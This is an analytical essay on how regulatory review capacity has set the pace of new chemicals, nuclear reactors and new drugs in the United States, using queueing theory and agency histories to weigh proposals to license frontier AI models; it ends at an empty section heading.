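# Regulatory review backlogs and delegated certification as precedents for pacing AI by oversight capacity

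## How a permit requirement can set the pace of a technology

Under permit review, no one may sell, build or operate a product until a regulator has examined and approved it. American law requires this review for new drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft designs, among many other things. Its purpose is to keep dangerous products out of use, but it can also slow a whole industry because regulators have a limited number of examiners. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, where the agency studies one applicant's plan in detail, from general permits, where it describes a category of activity in advance and lets anyone who fits the description go ahead. Queues form mainly under specific permits, because each one takes an examiner's time.

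Some people now want a similar rule for artificial intelligence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several proposals to license the development or release of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. One is a suggestion to Congress by the emeritus professor Gary Marcus that it copy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. One form of the idea is to pace AI by oversight capacity, so that new models go ahead no faster than competent people can examine them. For decades, nuclear reactor licensing, drug approval at the FDA and aircraft certification at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have required products to pass review, and their records show what happens when reviewers fall behind.

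### A plain example: new chemicals

A smaller American programme shows the mechanism more simply. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which generally has 90 days to assess the risk. Until 2016, the company could start production when the 90 days ran out, unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Congress changed the law that year, and the company must now wait for a formal finding from EPA, even if it takes longer than 90 days.

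Congress changed the default rule, which settles what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency used to make a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and let the rest go to market without one. Now it must make a finding on every notice, which is roughly five times the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. One in ten of the notices that arrived in 2018 was still open in May 2022. In a 2026 count by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, 416 of 453 new chemicals under review were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year.

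The mistakes an overloaded office makes depend on the default rule for products it hasn't finished reviewing. If products may proceed once the review deadline passes, a shortage of reviewers means that some are released only partly examined, and harmful ones are more likely to be among them. If products must wait for approval, the shortage causes good ones to be delayed or refused. Reviewer capacity can set the pace of a technology only when products must wait.

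The second error can reduce safety as well as cost money. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review leaves people exposed to the older substance for longer. Industry has an interest in faster review, but the argument is sound wherever the new chemical is safer. An environmental health group replied that Congress wanted a thorough evaluation before new chemicals enter commerce, and that speed is the wrong measure of EPA's performance.

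### Throughput and review time

People who call a regulator slow may be referring to its throughput, which is the number of reviews it completes per unit of time, or its review time, which is how long an application takes from submission to decision. An office can decide 50 applications every year whether each one takes two months or three years.

A theorem connects the two. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, restates the result he published in 1961:

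L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time each spends there. The relation holds because L and W can both be calculated from the same total, the time all applications spend waiting over some period. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average size of the pile, and dividing it by the number of applications gives the average wait. The argument does not depend on the order in which the office takes its files or on how irregularly they arrive.

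According to EPA's figures, companies submitted 84 notices between October 2024 and March 2025, a rate of 168 a year, and an average of about 423 were pending. The formula divides 423 by 168, which gives an average wait of 2.5 years. This is an estimate because it assumes the programme was steady, but the number pending did stay between 409 and 432 throughout those months. For the average notice to take 90 days at that rate of submission, the number pending would have to fall to about 40.

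Little's law does not predict how the wait will change as an office gets busier. That takes a model of the queue. The simplest one, which Wu (2026), in *Queuing models*, derives for engineering students at MIT, gives

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates per year and W in years. It assumes that applications arrive at random around a steady average, that a single desk handles them one at a time, that the time each one needs also varies at random, and that the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. No agency fits this exactly. For an office that can complete 50 reviews a year, the model gives:

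| Applications per year | Average review time | Average number pending | Decisions per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1.2 months | 4 | 40 |
| 45 | 2.4 months | 9 | 45 |
| 48 | 6 months | 24 | 48 |
| 49 | 12 months | 49 | 49 |
| 55 | rises without limit | grows by about 5 a year | 50 |

Increasing applications by a fifth, from 40 to 48, makes the wait five times as long. Applicants wait even though the office could in principle handle every application, because applications bunch up and reviewers can't use the idle hours of a quiet month in a busy one. Up to this point, the office still decides as many applications as it receives, so review delays products without reducing how many arrive.

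At 55 applications a year, the office still completes only 50 reviews, so the backlog grows for as long as the imbalance lasts and reviewer capacity sets the pace. In practice, applicants lose heart or politicians intervene before the backlog grows indefinitely. Because waits rise steeply as applications approach capacity, a small increase in capacity can shorten them considerably. With 48 applications a year, raising capacity from 50 reviews to 52 cuts the average wait from six months to three.

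### When a delay becomes a speed limit

The single desk in that model is a simplification that affects the average review time. Fifty reviews a year could also come from 25 teams that each need six months per application. Capacity would be the same, but the average review time could not fall below six months, even with no queue.

Suppose every application takes exactly six months to review and a team is always free to start on it. Each product reaches the market six months later than it otherwise would, but after an initial six-month gap, as many products come out each year as companies submit, whether that is ten or a thousand. A fixed review time therefore does not cap the rate as long as reviews run in parallel. This requires enough staff, since by Little's law a thousand applications a year at six months each means 500 under review at any moment. A bare waiting period, like those in some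 proposals for frontier AI, would not require reviewers, because nobody has to examine anything while the time passes.

This changes if each product depends on the one before. Suppose a new generation takes twelve months to develop and six to review, and work on the next cannot begin until the regulator has approved the last. The cycle is then eighteen months instead of twelve, and six years yield four generations instead of six. The delay recurs with every generation, and hiring more staff reduces it only if they shorten each individual review. The same delay also slows progress more when development is faster. If development takes only three months, a six-month review lengthens the cycle to nine months, and progress runs at a third of the speed it would have without review.

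A permit requirement delays every generation of a technology only if work on the next generation has to wait for approval of the current one. It may have to wait if engineers need to learn from the current product in operation, or if its sales fund the successor. A company that can start on the successor in its own laboratory during the review loses the six months only once.

### Five responses to a backlog

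ACUS (2023), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observes that applicants, Congress and the press push agencies to decide faster when backlogs grow. Governments have responded in five main ways, which affect different factors that determine the size of a backlog.

The obvious way to reduce a backlog is to hire more reviewers, often with user fees paid by applicants. When an agency is near full capacity, a few extra reviewers can make a large difference, but they need time to train. EPA officials told GAO that new staff may have to work alongside senior colleagues for a long while before they can review a chemical alone, which takes those colleagues away from their own reviews. Fees can also raise less than expected. A 2016 law let EPA recover up to 25% of its chemicals programme's costs from industry, but EPA says its first fee rule brought in only about 13% of estimated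 costs, and that the estimate was itself too low.

Congress can also set a deadline for the regulator to act. The FDA has worked to deadlines of this kind since 1992. A deadline adds no capacity by itself, so much depends on what happens when the agency misses it. Yidi Wu notes in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on penalties, such as court orders or "hammer" provisions, which take effect automatically once the date has passed. An agency can also meet a deadline formally while taking much longer to decide. EPA's programme with a 90-day review period finished fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 calendar days, yet nearly always met the deadline as EPA counts it. Applicants may agree to suspend the review period, and almost all of those with slow reviews did, so EPA does not consider those decisions late. EPA's own search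 of six years of records found 22 late decisions without a suspension, which it attributed to data entry errors.

Giving some applications less scrutiny reduces the work per application. EPA's review period is 30 days instead of 90 for certain chemicals that a company will make in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. EPA acknowledged in 2025 that a backlog had still built up on this lighter track over the previous four years.

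Regulators can also add capacity by letting outsiders do review work. EPA's contractors draft hazard reports and calculate risks, while only officials write rules and policy. Delegated certification goes much further, because the regulator authorises people outside the agency, often the applicant's own employees, to find that a product complies. The FAA relies on it heavily, and did so for the Boeing 737 MAX. Delegation makes up for the shortage of government reviewers, but it exposes reviewers who work for the applicant to pressure from their employer.

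Finally, applicants may be able to avoid the reviewer by going to another agency with the power to approve, or by using a legal category that needs no permit. Chemical users can easily avoid waiting for a new chemical by continuing to buy the old one. Manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) said that delays give existing products a competitive advantage over new ones. These alternatives shorten the queue by removing applicants from it, so a falling backlog doesn't always mean that review has improved.

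There is little evidence on which of these works. *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by researchers who studied the question for ACUS, reports that there had been little systematic study of what causes delay, or of what speeds decisions up without making them worse. The remaining evidence comes from the histories of particular agencies.

### Was the reviewer the binding limit?

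A long review queue and a stagnant technology can coexist without one causing the other. The product may cost too much, or customers may not want it. Standards may change halfway through, so everyone has to redo finished work. Applications may be so poor that no reviewer could approve them. The requirement can also be expensive even when review is quick. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of drug-style regulation is the experiments a firm must run before it applies, not the agency's decision.

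The question for each case is whether noticeably more products would have come into use, or come into use sooner, if the regulator had had many more competent reviewers. The useful evidence is how throughput changed when staffing did, how long files sat with the applicant instead of the agency, and whether companies went on to build what the regulator had approved.

EPA's backlog of new-chemicals reviews reflects a fall in output rather than rising demand. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023 companies submitted 666 notices and EPA completed 476, even though submissions were running at about half their 2017 level. Completed notices fell from 319 in fiscal 2020 to 184 the year after. That drop followed a reorganisation in October 2020 that moved about 15% of the new-chemicals reviewers to other work, and by June 2022 the division had two human health assessors left. The timing supports EPA's own explanation,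 a shortage of staff. But a 15% loss of reviewers seems too small to explain a 42% fall in output by itself, so other causes probably contributed.

The applications caused part of the delay. EPA looked at 94 cases in which additional information from the company had forced it to revise its engineering assessment, and found that it had reworked some reviews several times. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were waiting on the applicant, 55 for information and 81 for a signature. Management may also have contributed. GAO concluded in 2025 that the division did not follow most key practices for running such a programme. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, read this finding as support for the manufacturers against EPA's account.

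Approval also did not always lead to production. From June 2016 to April 2025, EPA cleared 1,778 notices, with or without restrictions, and received 1,423 reports that a company had begun to make or import a chemical, some of which may relate to earlier clearances. For the approved chemicals that companies never made, the permit was not the last obstacle. In April 2025, 291 notices, about two-thirds of those pending, were with EPA's own staff. For these, the agency was the immediate limit, though it is still disputed how much extra reviewers alone would have shortened the wait.

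## Reactor licensing, 1954–1988

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States. It also made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. Companies proposed several kinds of reactor, and nobody had run any of them for long. The AEC therefore had no general standards to check a design against and judged each application individually.

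### Two licences for each reactor

An electric utility needed the agency's approval twice. It first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis of the planned plant. When the plant was nearly complete, the utility applied for an operating licence, which allowed it to load fuel and start up. Walker and Wellock (2010), the regulator's own historians, explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the two steps let construction begin while the AEC was still investigating safety questions. According to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, engineers had designed only 30 to 35% of a reactor when reviewers examined it for a construction permit.

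This arrangement caused a political row in 1956. A consortium led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar type than the usual water-cooled models, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commissioners approved construction anyway, by three to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before operating the plant. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the committee permanent, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, recount that after the plant began running, a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies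 without releasing radiation.

By the 1970s, staff engineers sent each applicant two rounds of questions, usually several hundred in all, and then wrote a safety report. The 15-member advisory committee reviewed the project separately, while other staff assessed its environmental effects. A three-member licensing board then held the hearing, where residents, environmental groups and state governments could cross-examine witnesses as "intervenors". The losing side could go to an appeal board, the commissioners and the courts. The operating licence needed a further safety review, but after 1962 it needed a hearing only if someone asked for one. This two-stage process remained the only route until 1989, when the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), introduced a combined licence.

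### More reactors than reviewers

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, a price at which it expected to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers, and utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%, so the caseload per employee more than quadrupled. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970.

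The reactors were also becoming harder to review. Utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one much above 200. In a reactor that large, a melted core might break through the containment building, which the AEC had regarded as the last line of defence. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests showed little about how a real plant would behave. But they cast doubt on the calculations behind every application. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and held 135 days of hearings on them over a year and a half. Extra reviewers would have helped with the volume of applications,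 but they could not have settled whether the cooling systems would work without better experiments.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to take up environmental questions at a hearing only if a party raised them. One reason was its workload. Walker and Wellock describe the AEC's staff as "all but overwhelmed" by reactor applications, and the agency feared that full environmental reviews would delay licensing much further.

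Environmentalists sued over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. They won on 23 July 1971, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The court held that the AEC had to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits on its own initiative, rather than sit back "like an umpire" and wait for objections.

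The Calvert Cliffs ruling required the AEC to carry out an environmental review of every plant that was operating, under construction or waiting for a permit. Cohen (1979), in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, describes a tremendous backlog, and Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling delayed the decisions then pending by about two years. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* says the AEC halted all licensing for 18 months, but this cannot be literally true, because by Ehrlich's count the agency issued 14 construction permits in 1972. Congress was worried about power shortages, so for about a year from June 1972 it allowed the AEC to issue temporary operating licences without the environmental review.

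Environmental reviews recovered from the shock fairly quickly. They averaged 24 months for applications accepted in 1970 and about 14 months for those accepted from 1973 to 1975. Courts could still halt licensing. In July 1976 an appeals court struck down a rule on the effects of nuclear fuel production and waste, and the regulator issued no permits or licences for more than three months while it wrote a replacement.

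Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing in January 1975. Critics had long objected that the AEC promoted the industry it regulated, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster.

### The Congressional Budget Office study

By 1979 it took 10 to 11 years to plan, license and build a reactor, compared with 6 to 7 a decade earlier. The Carter administration had proposed a Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act to cut this to six years, and a House subcommittee asked the Congressional Budget Office what such a law could achieve. In the office's response, Ehrlich found that construction time had grown by more than permit review time. Average construction time rose from about five years to seven and a half, and permit reviews from one or two years to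 about three.

The study includes NRC data on how long construction permits took, by the year the agency accepted the application. Some of the later figures are projections.

| Year accepted | Reactors | Average months to permit | Average months if the utility did not postpone | Reactors postponed by the utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 18 | 37.5 | not given | not given |
| 1971 | 12 | 41.7 | 24.5 | 4 |
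| 1972 | 6 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 2 |
| 1973 | 32 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 16 |
| 1974 | 40 | 35.9 | 26.7 | 27 |
| 1975 | 9 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 5 |

The averages for 1970 and 1971 are much higher than the 18 months that Walker and Wellock give for 1970, because those applications were still pending when the Calvert Cliffs ruling came. Utilities chose much of the remaining delay themselves, postponing 54 of the 99 reactors in the rows for 1971 to 1975, 22 of them indefinitely. The four postponed reactors from 1971 all belonged to one project, Harris in North Carolina, whose owner had lowered its forecast of electricity demand. They waited 76 months, and without them the 1971 average falls from 41.7 months to 24.5.

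Reviews got longer even when the utility was not delaying the project. Ehrlich examined 24 projects that received permits in the mid-1970s. Their reviews took an average of 10 months longer than the NRC's target of 21 months. Questions about the basic reactor design delayed eight projects, geology seven, radiation containment six, and public hearings or interventions six. Ehrlich attributed about six months of the average delay to safety and environmental questions and about six to public participation, with some overlap. The study has no separate category for a shortage of reviewers, so understaffing could have contributed to any of these delays.

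Eighty-four reactors under construction were already delayed by an average of 26 months. Utilities' lower forecasts of demand accounted for 27% of the delay, trouble raising money for 19% and project management problems for 18%. The NRC's actions accounted for at most 8%, or two months per reactor. That share probably understates the effect of regulation, because Ehrlich measured delay against the completion date each utility announced when it received its permit. If safety rules had already led a utility to plan for a longer build, the extra time would not count as delay.

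Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay cost $8.9 million before the construction permit and $10.6 million after it, for a 1,100-megawatt plant due to open in 1987. Both figures include $2.5 million for generating the missing electricity from oil. The rest is inflation in the price of the remaining work and interest on money already spent. Inflation makes up $6.1 million of the first figure, but it is a doubtful cost because, as Ehrlich acknowledges, customers would also be paying in inflated dollars. Without it, a month's wait for a construction permit cost about $2.8 million. Interest was only $250,000 a month before the permit, but $5.4 million during construction. By the same method, a finished plant waiting for its operating licence would have cost its owner about $10 million a month in interest alone.

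Ehrlich concluded that changes to the law could affect only about a third of all delay. The most promising reforms were standard designs and early approval of sites. When four power stations shared one design, the NRC's safety review took 2.5 staff-years per application instead of 10, which freed as much staff time as hiring many more reviewers would have. But approving a standard design took so much work that four or five utilities had to use it before the effort was worthwhile, and orders for new reactors were declining. Standardisation also meant freezing the technology while the NRC still had more than 100 unresolved safety issues. If everything worked, the bill would save 12 to 18 months of licensing time per reactor by the later 1980s. Saving 18 months would cut a plant's construction cost by 9% and the cost of its electricity by about 7%.

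### The pause after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise the core was losing water, and they cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, although very little radiation escaped. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences. It began to allow fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, and granted the next full-power licence that August, 17 months after the accident. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors at full power.

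Some completed plants were delayed by problems that more reviewers could not have solved. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a nearly finished reactor at Diablo Canyon in California stood idle while the NRC reconsidered the earthquake risk from a fault two miles away. After the accident, the NRC required every plant to have an evacuation plan for the area within 10 miles and expected state and local governments to help write it. New York refused to help for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts refused for Seabrook, across the border in New Hampshire. The whole process from construction permit to operating licence also grew longer. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, it took six years for the first reactor (1970 to 1976) and 13 for the second (1974 to 1987).

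President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had neglected safety overall. For example, when the NRC labeled a problem "generic" because it affected several plants, staff could finish licensing an individual plant without solving it. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, adds that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had not considered most of them important. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC then set up an office to study operating experience and placed at least two resident inspectors at each site.

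A heavy licensing workload probably contributed to this neglect, because the same agency had to process new applications and monitor a growing number of operating plants. The commission also blamed attitudes that survived from the AEC's years as a promoter of nuclear power. Time spent on licensing may still have made plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors and finds that a 1% longer review for the operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. The result holds under many statistical controls, but review times were not randomly assigned, so plants with long reviews may have differed in other ways.

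### What ended the first reactor boom

Reactor manufacturers saw licensing as a major cause of the fall in orders. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974. In 1975 and 1976 they cancelled more than they ordered, and after 1978 they ordered none. The decline therefore began well before Three Mile Island, though the accident made a recovery less likely.

Cohen's count of applications can be set beside Ehrlich's count of construction permits:

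| Years | Applications | Permits issued | Average months for permits issued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–68 | 53 | 42 | 12 |
| 1969–71 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 1972–74 | 70 | 37 | 34 |
| 1975–77 | 14 | 29 | 31 |

Until 1974 the regulator was falling behind on applications, plausibly in part because it had too few reviewers. From 1975 it issued twice as many permits as it received applications, as reviewers worked through the backlog and utilities had largely stopped applying.

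Even in the earlier years, faster permits might not have produced many more reactors. *Nuclear regulation*, an article from the California Institute of Technology, finds that bottlenecks among the industry's suppliers matched those in licensing before 1972, and that utilities caused the delays after 1974. Permits also held up less work than their timing suggests, because from 1974 the regulator let utilities prepare their sites once the environmental review was complete. For applications accepted in 1973, construction began after 21 months on average, ten months before the permit arrived. By November 1978, 90 reactors were under construction and only 34 were awaiting construction permits.

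Weak demand and financing problems explain much of the collapse. Higher oil prices after 1973 led people to use less electricity than utilities had forecast, and higher interest rates made large projects harder to finance. Between September and November 1974 alone, utilities delayed at least 19 reactors for financial reasons. Ehrlich considered whether investors were reacting to licensing risks, and cited a New York State study in which a utility's choice between coal and nuclear fuel had no effect on the price of its securities.

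The case against licensing rests partly on cost, but studies disagree about how much delays added. Cohen reports estimates that each month of delay in obtaining a construction permit added more than two-thirds of one percent to the cost of a plant, or at least 12% for an 18-month delay. She also cites Mooz of the RAND Corporation (1978), who found that permit time probably did not significantly affect plant costs. Cohen also argues, independently of these estimates, that a utility that needed ten or twelve years to open a plant had to predict demand that far ahead, which was almost impossible after 1973. Slow licensing thus made nuclear power a riskier choice just as forecasts were failing, even if falling demand was the immediate reason for cancelling a reactor.

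Regulation also raised costs in ways largely unrelated to the queue. Up to 1978, the regulator required design changes in every application it approved, and Consolidated Edison closed its first reactor at Indian Point rather than install a new emergency cooling system. Cohen studied licensing cases covering 116 reactors and concluded that delays came mainly from the staff's uncertainty about safety, and that opponents' procedural tactics mostly failed. More reviewers could have shortened the wait in the years when applications outnumbered permits, but stricter requirements would still have raised costs and demand would still have fallen.

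## The drug lag and the FDA's backlog, 1938–1991

Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, so it is hard to know how many more they would have built under a faster regulator. Drug companies kept applying to the FDA, which makes the harm from delay easier to study. Economists and doctors began to measure it in the early 1970s, after Congress reversed the default rule for new drugs.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

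In 1937, 105 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that a Tennessee company had made with a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* traces the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to the public outcry. Under the act, a company had to file a new drug application with evidence that its product was safe. It could then start selling the drug unless the FDA rejected the application within 60 days, which the agency could do only on limited grounds.

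The act barely regulated drugs that were still being tested. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes how more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets of the sedative thalidomide reached 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, and women who took them early in pregnancy had ten deformed babies. The toll was far higher in Europe, where the drug was on sale. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the company had not tested it properly. She kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60-day deadline restarted. A determined reviewer could therefore extend the deadline, but the default still favoured the applicant.

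According to *Orphans in the Market*, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to lower drug prices lacked support until the thalidomide disaster, after which Congress dropped most of the price provisions and passed a version about safety and effectiveness. Under these 1962 amendments, a company needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people and its explicit approval to sell it. The company also had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug worked.

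The law still set a deadline. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) explains that the FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. But if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Congress had made the same change for drugs that it would make for new chemicals in 2016, so a shortage of reviewers now delayed approvals.

### What reviewers had to read

A new drug application contains the results of animal tests and human trials, a description of how the company will make the drug, and the proposed label. FDA doctors and scientists judge whether the trials support the claims and whether the benefits justify the side effects. According to *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process*, the agency today also reviews the label and inspects the manufacturing site.

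These files grew much longer. Seidman quotes figures from the manufacturer Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a form of epinephrine in 1938 and 430 pages for another drug in 1958. Its application for a contraceptive in 1962 ran to 12,370 pages, and its application for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968 ran to about 72,000, in 167 volumes. The drugs were very different, so the law does not explain all of the growth. Even so, the time needed to read an application grew from an afternoon for one reviewer to months for a team.

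Reviewers also had to decide how much proof was enough. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that no trial he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. This left individual reviewers a lot of discretion. FDA staff told Seidman about one official with power over heart drugs who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs.

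Hiring more people who thought like this official would not have helped. FDA managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and approvals followed after they moved two heart specialists to other work in 1972. A government investigation later found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline sceptical reviewers, but concluded that they had acted on their own convictions and that industry did not control the agency.

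### How long reviews took, and why

Estimates of review time differ because researchers counted different sets of applications. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), who call their data crude, give the early figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The latest are in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004).

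| Applications | Average months to approval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 7 | Grabowski and colleagues |
| After 1967 | 27 | Grabowski and colleagues |
| Submitted in 1975 | 20 | GAO |
| Approved in fiscal 1978 | 34 | FDA |
| 1979–86 | 34 | Berndt and colleagues |
| 1987–92 | 28 | Berndt and colleagues |

GAO explained in testimony to Congress why the two figures from the 1970s differed. The FDA's average covered every drug it approved in one year, including some submitted several years earlier. GAO followed the applications submitted in a single year and left out any still unapproved when it counted.

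The most familiar figure for review time in the 1980s is 29 months. Kronquist (2011), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, gives it as the average for the decade, but *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency physicians, gives it as the median for 1987. For the same year, Oncology News International's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times* reports an average of 33 months, from a later GAO study. A few very long reviews would put the average above the median. Whichever measure is right, most of the increase in review times came between 1962 and 1967, not during the 1980s, and the averages in the table fell slightly after 1986.

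Kronquist, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blames the delays partly on understaffing. Some evidence supports this. GAO attributed 17 of the 20 months it counted to the FDA and three to the companies, whereas utilities had caused much of the delay in reactor licensing. GAO's *FDA Resources* (1989) found that the agency's staff had shrunk by 7.5% since 1980 while new laws and public health crises added to its duties. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported on an FDA study that counted 82% more applications for experimental products in 1989 than in 1980. The agency said it would need 2,800 people for drug reviews by 1997, an increase of 1,025.

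These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The 7.5% covers the whole agency, including staff who didn't work on drugs, and the request for 1,025 posts came from the organisation that would receive them. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Internal Assessment of Resource Needs Recommended by GAO*, GAO complained that the FDA had never properly worked out how many people it needed. The timing doesn't fit well either, because average approval times fell in the 1980s while total staff was shrinking.

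GAO's earlier investigation had found several causes of delay that extra staff would not necessarily remove: vague guidelines on what to submit, scientific disagreements with companies, slow communication, frequent changes of reviewer during an application, and an uneven spread of work. The FDA was also poor at prioritizing urgent work. Important drugs took almost as long to review as minor ones, GAO told Congress in *Food and Drug Administration's Efforts to Speed Up the Drug Review Process*.

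Better evidence on staffing comes from the years after 1992, when company fees paid for more reviewers. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research, cites one study that attributes the faster reviews to additional staff, regardless of how they were funded, and another that links heavier workloads to longer reviews. Understaffing therefore probably lengthened reviews in the 1980s too, although the 1962 law had created much of the reviewers' work.

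### Peltzman and the missing drugs

Far fewer new drugs reached American patients after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound that nobody has marketed before:

| Years | New chemical entities | Their share of prescription drug sales at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% |

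In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to work out how much of this fall the amendments had caused and whether it mattered. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model in which companies introduce more drugs after demand grows, measured by factors such as the number of prescriptions. He used the model to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. The actual numbers were much lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

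Peltzman considered whether the missing drugs might have been useless. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been misleading doctors, demand for a new drug would fall as they learned from experience. But demand four years after launch was close to demand at the start, both before and after 1962, so doctors had apparently wasted little money on drugs that didn't work. By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that having fewer ineffective drugs saved patients about $100 million a year. But they lost $300–400 million a year from the reduced flow of drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

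The most serious objection is to the first step, because the gap between prediction and reality would also include the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Better toxicology may have led them to run more safety tests whatever the law required. Thalidomide must have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that fewer adventurous drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

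Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and fears after thalidomide, but until 1971 they did not have to prove formally that a drug worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell nearly sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain, so a large part of the American decline would probably have happened without the amendments. After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that the amendments had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 2.3. The estimate may be too low, because it treats the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation even though Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963.

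It is harder to settle whether the lost drugs were any good. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts did not agree on which drugs were important, that most academic lists showed a decline, and that new drugs' share of sales had fallen along with their number. Peltzman cited expert panels that rated fewer than a tenth of new chemical entities as ineffective, both before and after 1962.

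Evidence on the other side comes from the FDA's re-examination of drugs already on the market, which the 1962 law prompted. Of the 3,443 products the agency had dealt with by 1984, it found 1,051 (about 30%) ineffective. This result and the panels' can both be right, since the FDA looked at products of every kind and the panels judged only new compounds. But the FDA's result shows that doctors had been prescribing many products that did not work, which casts doubt on Peltzman's use of their purchases to measure a drug's value. Senator Gaylord Nelson made a similar objection when Peltzman testified in 1973. An economist who later advised the government's review panel thought the evidence too weak for any firm conclusion about the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

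### Wardell's comparison with Britain

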